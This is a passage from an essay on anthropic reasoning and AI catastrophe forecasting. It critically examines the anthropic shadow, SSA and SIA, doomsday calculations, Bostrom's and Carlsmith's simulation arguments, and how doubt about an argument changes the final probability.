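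Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends a class close to this one. He argues that people able to think about these questions have existed for only about 50 years, so no earlier observers could have recorded our good luck. He then considers an objection from SIA. Suppose planets have a half-life of 100 million years in one universe and 200 million in another. After 4.5 billion years, the safer universe has about six million times as many surviving planets, so SIA strongly favours it. (His paper gives 500 million, which seems to be an arithmetical error.) He replies that some minimum danger may apply to every Earth-like planet in every universe, in which case SIA can't favour a safer alternative.

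This rescue depends on SSA with a specially chosen reference class, and that choice is as arbitrary here as in the doomsday argument. The consequences for the near future are also small, because even if planets like ours had a half-life of only ten million years, the chance of a natural catastrophe in the next century would be about one in 140,000.

Turchin is more concerned about "anthropic fragility". He argues that if the Earth's climate has stayed habitable by luck, a fairly small human disturbance might push it past an unknown threshold. In the same way, an overinflated balloon may survive for a while if left alone but burst at the touch of a pin. He thinks runaway warming is the primary danger of this kind. The possibility deserves study, but there is reason to take it seriously even without an anthropic shadow, because a long record of natural changes can't show what happens when human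 activity exceeds their range.

### A catastrophe with no track record

No intelligence explosion has happened on Earth, so there is no observed frequency for an anthropic shadow to distort. Estimating the chance of one now is like estimating the chance of an eruption in the supervolcano model before the first period begins. The record is empty whatever that chance is, so it favours no estimate over another. The shadow therefore doesn't support the view that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, nor is our survival so far evidence that AI is safe.

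Karlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, applies the idea to the future instead of the past. He assumes that dangerous advanced AI will come soon, that aligning it with human interests is very hard, and that the correct version of SSA is the one that samples moments of observation. Worlds that survive will contain far more such moments than worlds that don't, so he infers that we probably live in a world that survives. For this to happen, something has to stop AI development in time. He therefore takes seriously the possibility of a catastrophe by the early 2030s that falls short of extinction but delays AI by years or decades.

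His two main candidates are a biological attack that people blame on AI and a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, where factories make the most advanced chips. He guesses that a conventional war would delay advanced AI by perhaps five years and a nuclear war by several decades. He also suggests that the anthropic shadow may have "programmed" the improbable rise of Taiwan's chip industry.

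The inference leaves out the fact that we live early, which under SSA is evidence against a vast future. Under SIA, our early position only cancels the extra weight SIA gives to a larger future, so Karlin should return to whatever he believed beforehand. He tries to avoid this by supposing that future beings remember or simulate people like us. His conclusion then depends on how many simulations they run and whether the simulated people are conscious, which he admits nobody knows.

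The delays are also too short for some versions of the argument. A commenter sympathetic to the shadow says that a war would have to lead to enough additional observers to outnumber everyone who lived before it, and suggests a delay of about 1,000 years. At 140 million births a year, a five-year delay adds 700 million people, or about 0.6% of the births so far. A 1,000-year delay adds 140 billion, which would slightly more than double the total.

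Another commenter compares the theory to belief in magic and says it is probably wrong if it implies that prophecy is real. Bostrom's Adam expected a wounded deer to appear because it would prevent a large population, while Karlin expects a war because it would allow one. Both reason that the number of people who might live later makes an earlier event more likely, although nothing connects that number to the event's causes.

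Karlin offers the argument as a hypothesis and says its central assumption could be false. He adds that AI might turn out to be safe or remain far off, and that waiting might be more dangerous than going ahead. Before adding any anthropic reasoning, he puts the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2050 at 10% to 50%. That estimate rests on military, economic and political evidence, so a forecaster can assess it without deciding how to count future observers.

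## How simulated observers and other inputs change the result

In the original two-outcome calculation, the forecaster gave catastrophe a prior probability of 1%, assumed that it would end history after 2 × 10¹¹ births, and became almost certain of it. How much her probability changes depends on the size of the large future she imagines, what other futures she considers, whether advanced civilisations simulate people like her, and how much she trusts the argument. The illustrative calculations in this section change one input at a time and use SSA unless otherwise stated.

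### The size of the large future

| Minds in the large future | Bayes factor for catastrophe | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 5 | 4.8% |
| 10¹³ | 50 | 34% |
| 10¹⁴ | 500 | 83% |
| 10²⁰ | 5 × 10⁸ | 99.99998% |
| 10⁴⁰ | 5 × 10²⁸ | 1 − 2 × 10⁻²⁷ |

Most of the rise in the probability of catastrophe comes at the smaller estimates of the large future's population. It reaches 50% at about 2 × 10¹³ minds, only 200 times the number of births so far. At 10¹⁶ minds, Sandberg's rough figure for another billion years on Earth, it is already 99.8%, so whether humanity would also settle the galaxy makes little practical difference to the forecast.

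The probability of flourishing falls in proportion to the number of minds, so the expected number of minds in a flourishing future is about 2 × 10¹³ whether flourishing means 10²⁰ minds or 10⁴⁰. Carlsmith points out that this makes it hard to get a high expected population just by imagining a bigger future. Hanson's leverage penalty likewise made it hard for the mugger to raise the expected payoff just by promising more.

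The table assumes that all flourishing futures have the same population. Suppose the forecaster instead thinks a flourishing future has a 1% chance of being small, with 10¹² people in all, and a 99% chance of having 10²⁰ minds. Her final probability of flourishing is then about 17% instead of one in five million. If she raises the chance of it being small to 10%, her final probability of flourishing is 66%. Nearly all of this probability belongs to the small future, and the large one remains extremely improbable.

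The date of the catastrophe matters much less. If it came after 10¹² births instead of 2 × 10¹¹, the Bayes factor against a future of 10²⁰ minds would fall from 500 million to 100 million, and she would still be nearly certain of catastrophe.

### A prior over every possible total

The forecaster could instead use Gott's Bayesian version, which covers every possible total number of births N rather than just two outcomes, with a prior proportional to 1/N. After updating on her birth rank, she would assign a 5% chance to a total of at least 2 × 10¹², which is 20 times the births so far. Humanity would take about 13,600 years to reach that total at 140 million births a year.

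The result depends heavily on how fast the prior falls. For a prior proportional to 1/Nᵃ, the chance that total births will be at least Y times the births so far is 1/Yᵃ.

| Prior proportional to | Chance of at least 2 × 10¹² births | Chance of at least 10²⁰ births |
|---|---|---|
| 1/N^0.1 | 74% | 13% |
| 1/N^0.5 | 22% | 0.003% |
| 1/N | 5% | 1 in a billion |
| 1/N² | 0.25% | 1 in 10¹⁸ |

The prior in the top row gives each factor of ten about eight times as much probability as the one before it, whereas the 1/N prior gives them all equal probability. The top-row prior therefore strongly favours enormous futures from the start. Changing the exponent from 1 to 0.1 makes a future of 10²⁰ births more than 100 million times as probable, yet none of these priors contains any information about AI, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle the exponent.

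### Bostrom's simulation argument

All these calculations assume that anyone who seems to live early in history really does. Bostrom questioned this in 2003. He argued that at least one of the following is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our stage survive to technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilisations spend much of their resources on simulating their ancestors.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a computer simulation.

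Bostrom assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would be conscious. According to Carlsmith, Bostrom estimates that simulating all of human mental history would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10⁴² operations a second. Even at the higher estimate, such a computer could simulate all of that history a million times in one second.

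Let p be the fraction of civilisations that reach maturity, i the fraction of those that want to simulate their ancestors, and S the average number of simulations that each of these runs. If each simulation contains as many people as the history it copies, the simulated share of people like us is

p × i × S / (p × i × S + 1)

Suppose only 1% of civilisations reach maturity, 1% of those are interested in running simulations, and each interested one runs a million. There are then 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one, so about 99% of people are simulated. That share stays close to 100% unless p (the fraction of civilisations that reach maturity) or i (the fraction of those that are interested) is extremely small.

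The formula can fail if the civilisations that run simulations are unusual. Suppose one civilisation has 10 early people and simulates them 1,000 times, while another has a billion early people and runs no simulations. The formula gives a simulated share of 500/501, but the true share is about one in 100,000. Bostrom and a co-author later proposed ways to fix the formula.

Bostrom then adds a principle of indifference. If you know that a fraction x of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and nothing about your own experiences suggests whether you are one of them, your probability of being simulated should be x. He originally suggested dividing one's confidence about evenly among the first two possibilities and the third, that we live in a simulation. In 2008 he put the probability of the third at around 20%.

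### Carlsmith's version

One objection is that Bostrom trusts our evidence selectively. The simulations he has in mind would save computation by leaving out distant stars and the inside of the Earth, so if we live in one, much of our astronomy is wrong. It is odd to give up the belief that the stars are real while keeping a physicist's estimate of what a planet-sized computer could do. Another objection is that if we live in a simulation, we have never observed the world that contains the computer running it, so we have little reason to think our estimates apply there.

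Carlsmith thinks defenders may be able to answer these objections, but he prefers a version of the simulation argument that doesn't depend on estimates of computing power. It starts with a group you know you belong to, such as people who seem to live early in their civilisation's history. If you knew only that nearly everyone in the group was simulated, you should think that you probably were too. If the rest of your evidence is about equally likely for simulated and unsimulated members, it shouldn't change your mind. You therefore can't give much probability to being an unsimulated member of a group that is almost entirely simulated.

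This limits how you can divide your confidence. If you give a 20% probability to a world with 999,999 simulated people like you for every unsimulated one, the probability that you live in that world and are unsimulated can be at most one in five million.

In one of Carlsmith's examples, a scientist has built a scanner that records the experiences of anyone in a white room. Pressing a button in the room will create a billion simulated people with exactly those experiences. You are in the room, you remember building the scanner, and you are about to press the button. Carlsmith would be uneasy about assuming he was the original. He would feel the same if the copies differed only in the random specks of light they saw. He doubts that a student's note saying the scanner now reproduced the specks correctly should change anyone's mind very much.

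He extends this to a case in which the government promises to simulate only squid people with tentacles. Many people conclude that because they have hands, they needn't worry about being simulated. He replies that some other species may be simulating humans who wrongly believe that they will go on to simulate squid people, and he sees no reason why that was less likely beforehand. He is less sure what to say if every simulated person would see a small tag saying that they are simulated.

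The argument seems strong when the copies are exact. It weakens as the group widens beyond exact copies, because it then relies on prior probabilities for whole species and civilisations, which nobody knows how to assign. But enough simulations can outweigh strong contrary evidence. If simulated people outnumber unsimulated people by a billion to one, and your experiences favour being unsimulated by a million to one, the odds are still a thousand to one in favour of your being simulated.

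Teruji Thomas has argued that we should be almost certain we live in a simulation. Suppose that, if you are unsimulated, you are 99 times as likely to be in a world with no simulations as in one with a billion simulated people for each unsimulated person. By the same reasoning as before, you must be a billion times as likely to be simulated in the second world as to be unsimulated there. Being simulated is therefore ten million times as likely as being unsimulated.

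Carlsmith replies that you don't have to keep the 99-to-1 odds. You could move nearly all of the 1% you had given to being unsimulated in the crowded world to being simulated there, leaving about a 1% chance that you are simulated. You could also reject the crowded world altogether, though he thinks this looks like a dogmatic way to avoid the conclusion. He doesn't know which adjustment is right, but all of them rule out a common forecast, in which we are unsimulated and our descendants will fill the future with simulations of people like us.

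### Adding simulated people to the calculation

Suppose that one in a million of the 10²⁰ minds in a flourishing future is a simulated person who seems to live early. That makes 10¹⁴ such people, a thousand for each real person who has lived so far. The chance of seeming to be among the first 10¹¹ people rises from one in a billion to about one in a million. Under catastrophe the chance is still one half, so the Bayes factor for catastrophe falls from 5 × 10⁸ to about 5 × 10⁵.

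| Share of the 10²⁰ minds that are simulated early people | Bayes factor for catastrophe | Catastrophe | You are simulated | You are really early in a large future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10⁸ | 99.99998% | 0 | 1 in 5 million |
| 1 in a million | 5 × 10⁵ | 99.98% | 0.02% | 1 in 5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 83% | 17% | 1 in 6 million |
| 1 in 10 | 5 | 4.8% | 95% | 1 in 100 million |

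Simulations weaken the case for catastrophe by shifting probability to the possibility that a large civilisation already exists and is simulating the forecaster. They don't make it more likely that she is living at the start of a large future. If she is simulated, her own apparent civilisation may have little future because, as Carlsmith notes, simulating an enormous population would take an enormous amount of computing power.

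The table also assumes that only a flourishing civilisation runs simulations. If machines take over and run just as many, a forecaster who counts machine minds as observers has to give takeover the same advantage, so simulations don't favour flourishing over takeover.

### Why anyone would simulate the eve of superintelligence

The share of simulated early people would be higher if advanced civilisations had a particular reason to study our period. In a 2012 talk, the investor Jaan Tallinn suggested that living while people are developing AI could be evidence that we live in a simulation.

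*Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* puts this in terms of likelihoods. Suppose superintelligence will be the most consequential event in history, and you are one of the first thousand people trying to influence it. If you are a random pick from the 10¹¹ people who have ever lived, the chance of that is one in 100 million. But a superintelligence might run many simulations of the events that lead to superintelligence, to learn what others exist and how they arise. It could save resources by simulating mainly the people whose choices matter most. If half the people in its simulations were early AI researchers, being one of them would favour the simulation hypothesis by a factor of 50 million.

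One commenter replies that everyone is special in some way, and that a man called Alex shouldn't be amazed that his name is Alex. The post's author answers that someone looking at the world from outside would have no reason to pick out Alex, but would pick out the people who influenced the most important event in history. Another commenter compares the argument to picking a random number from an enormous range, where any result is improbable.

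The author's answer has some merit, because importance is less arbitrary than a name. But the Bayes factor also depends on what simulators would do, and the author admits that this part of the argument is shaky. Oddly, the argument also implies that a nurse who knows the same facts about AI should count her own job as evidence against this kind of simulation. If the researcher accepts the argument, she should also doubt that the nurse is conscious, because simulations that concentrate on early AI researchers would contain few conscious nurses.

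In the LessWrong post *Our Reality*, the simulator is a "paperclip maximizer", a superintelligence that pursues an arbitrary goal with no concern for people. As it expands through space, it may meet rivals with other goals, and it has to decide how heavily to arm itself and whether it could trade with them. There are far fewer kinds of evolved mind than possible superintelligences, so it simulates evolved species to see what sort of machines they build. To save computing power, it fakes most of history and the distant universe, and many of the simulated people may not be conscious.

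According to the post, this would explain why we live so close to the arrival of superintelligence, why we see no aliens, and why the world contains so much suffering. The post also lists observations that would fit almost any theory. It counts the world's complexity as evidence for a simulation because the simulator needs an accurate model, and it counts the simplicity of physical laws as evidence too because simple laws take little computation. It acknowledges that these two points conflict.

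They also list ways they could be wrong. Superintelligences might be able to predict each other without simulations. The maximizer might never expect to meet a rival, or it might find a more efficient way to estimate what evolved species build. Its simulations might contain no conscious beings. One commenter expands on the last two possibilities, noting that engineers don't simulate aircraft molecule by molecule. A machine that only needed to predict what kind of AI humans would build could use a much simpler model, perhaps with no conscious beings in it.

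The most serious objection is that the simulated people might not be conscious, since only conscious ones change the calculation. The post's argument depends on the maximizer faking the stars, and perhaps many of the people, to save resources. It would have the same reason to avoid simulating complete minds wherever a rough model was good enough.

Another commenter notes that a superintelligence with its makers' values would also want to know about its rivals. So even if we knew that a machine was simulating us to learn about its rivals, we couldn't infer that its makers had lost control of it.

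### Simulations and the great filter

SIA removes the ordinary doomsday effect but favours a great filter still ahead of us. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, written by Mark Xu from interviews with Carl Shulman, points out that this second result depends on an unstated assumption that only young civilisations contain people who seem to be at our stage. A civilisation that had spread through space could simulate vastly more such people.

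In the earlier filter example, 10¹² civilisations reached our stage if the filter was late, and only one did if it was early. About one civilisation spread in either case. Suppose each young civilisation contains 10¹¹ people. The table shows how strongly SIA favours the late filter when the civilisation that spreads runs simulations.

| Simulated people who seem to be at our stage | SIA's factor for a late filter |
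|---|---|
| None | 10¹² |
| 10¹⁴ | 10⁹ |
| 10²³ | 2 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.001 |

The number of simulations therefore has to be enormous. If one in a million of 10²⁰ minds were simulated, a factor of a billion would still favor a late filter. With 10²⁹ minds, close to Sandberg's estimate for a settled Milky Way, the same fraction would nearly remove that factor.

The post also compares universes with different amounts of settled space. If civilisations often spread, they can use nearly all the available resources, and SIA favours universes where those resources support people like us. Suppose an expanding civilisation simulates a trillion times as many people at our stage per galaxy as would live there in a universe full of young civilisations that all fail. SIA then favours simulation over doom by a trillion to one. About one expanding civilisation in each reachable region is enough to use the resources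 there, since more would only divide them. A filter that stopped nearly all civilisations from spreading would reduce the number of simulations, so SIA counts against it.

Xu and Shulman argue that someone who accepts SIA's trillion-to-one weighting toward a late filter has no good reason to ignore the same kind of weighting toward simulations. They don't endorse SIA itself.

Carlsmith doubts that the reasoning should stop there either. Some possible universes contain civilisations obsessed with simulating you at this exact moment, and SIA would favour those universes even more. SIA also seems to make an infinite universe certain, and he knows of no good way to compare the numbers of observers in different infinite universes. He still prefers SIA to SSA, but he is unsure how to apply it to the real world. His caution seems right, because a conclusion that reverses each time somebody thinks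 of a universe with more observers isn't much use for forecasting what AI will do.

### Doubt about the argument itself

Every one of these results assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let X be a catastrophe, and let A mean that an argument about its probability is sound. Then

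P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion. You think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

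A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill. A sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding or copying.

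The formula also applies to arguments that make an event look almost certain, where doubt lowers the probability. Suppose the forecaster has some confidence in SSA and puts the rest in a rule that leaves her 1% prior unchanged. The results below assume a large future of 10²⁰ minds.

| Confidence in SSA | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 50.5% |
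| 100% | 99.99998% |

Her final probability now depends mostly on how much she trusts SSA, and little on how many minds the large future has. With 1% confidence in SSA, her probability is 1.8% if that future has 10¹⁴ minds and 2.0% if it has 10⁴⁰.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, each of which can fail. Here the theory is SSA with some reference class, the model is the list of outcomes and their populations, and the calculation is an easily checked division. The theory is by far the most doubtful. An independent second argument would reduce that doubt, but Leslie's, Gott's and Mogensen's arguments all treat us as random picks from the people who ever live, so they all fail if that assumption is wrong.

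### Averaging across rules

The 2% result averages the answers from two rules, which is open to dispute. One alternative treats SSA as a hypothesis that evidence can count against. Under SSA, someone 99% confident of a large future should have given herself only about a 0.5% chance of being among the first 10¹¹ people. If the rival rule made her certain to be among them, then being early is evidence against SSA by a factor of 200. Her confidence in SSA falls from 1% to about 0.005%, and her probability of catastrophe rises only from 1% to about 1.005%.

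A defender of averaging can answer that SSA is a rule for assigning likelihoods, not a prediction about who the forecaster will be. Someone else could reject both methods and say that the forecaster should follow the correct rule, even if she is unsure which one it is. Her probability would then be either 1% or close to certainty. Averaging seems most sensible for someone who has to make a forecast before the question is settled, but it has no special authority.

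### The disputed prior for AI catastrophe

The last input is the 1% itself. It can't be based on how often past intelligence explosions ended badly, because none has happened. A sceptic can say that any such number only expresses the forecaster's feelings. Others reply that people have to act on some estimate, and that a forecaster who is well calibrated on other one-off events, such as elections and wars, deserves some trust on this one. That reply is weaker when the event is unlike any she has been tested on.

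We can see how much the result depends on the prior without agreeing on one. With a future of 10²⁰ minds and 1% confidence in SSA, a prior of 0.1% becomes 1.1%, 10% becomes 10.9%, and 50% becomes 50.5%. The anthropic argument adds at most one percentage point here, so two people with very different priors still end up far apart. With complete confidence in SSA, even a prior of 0.1% becomes 99.9998%, so their initial disagreement about AI hardly matters.
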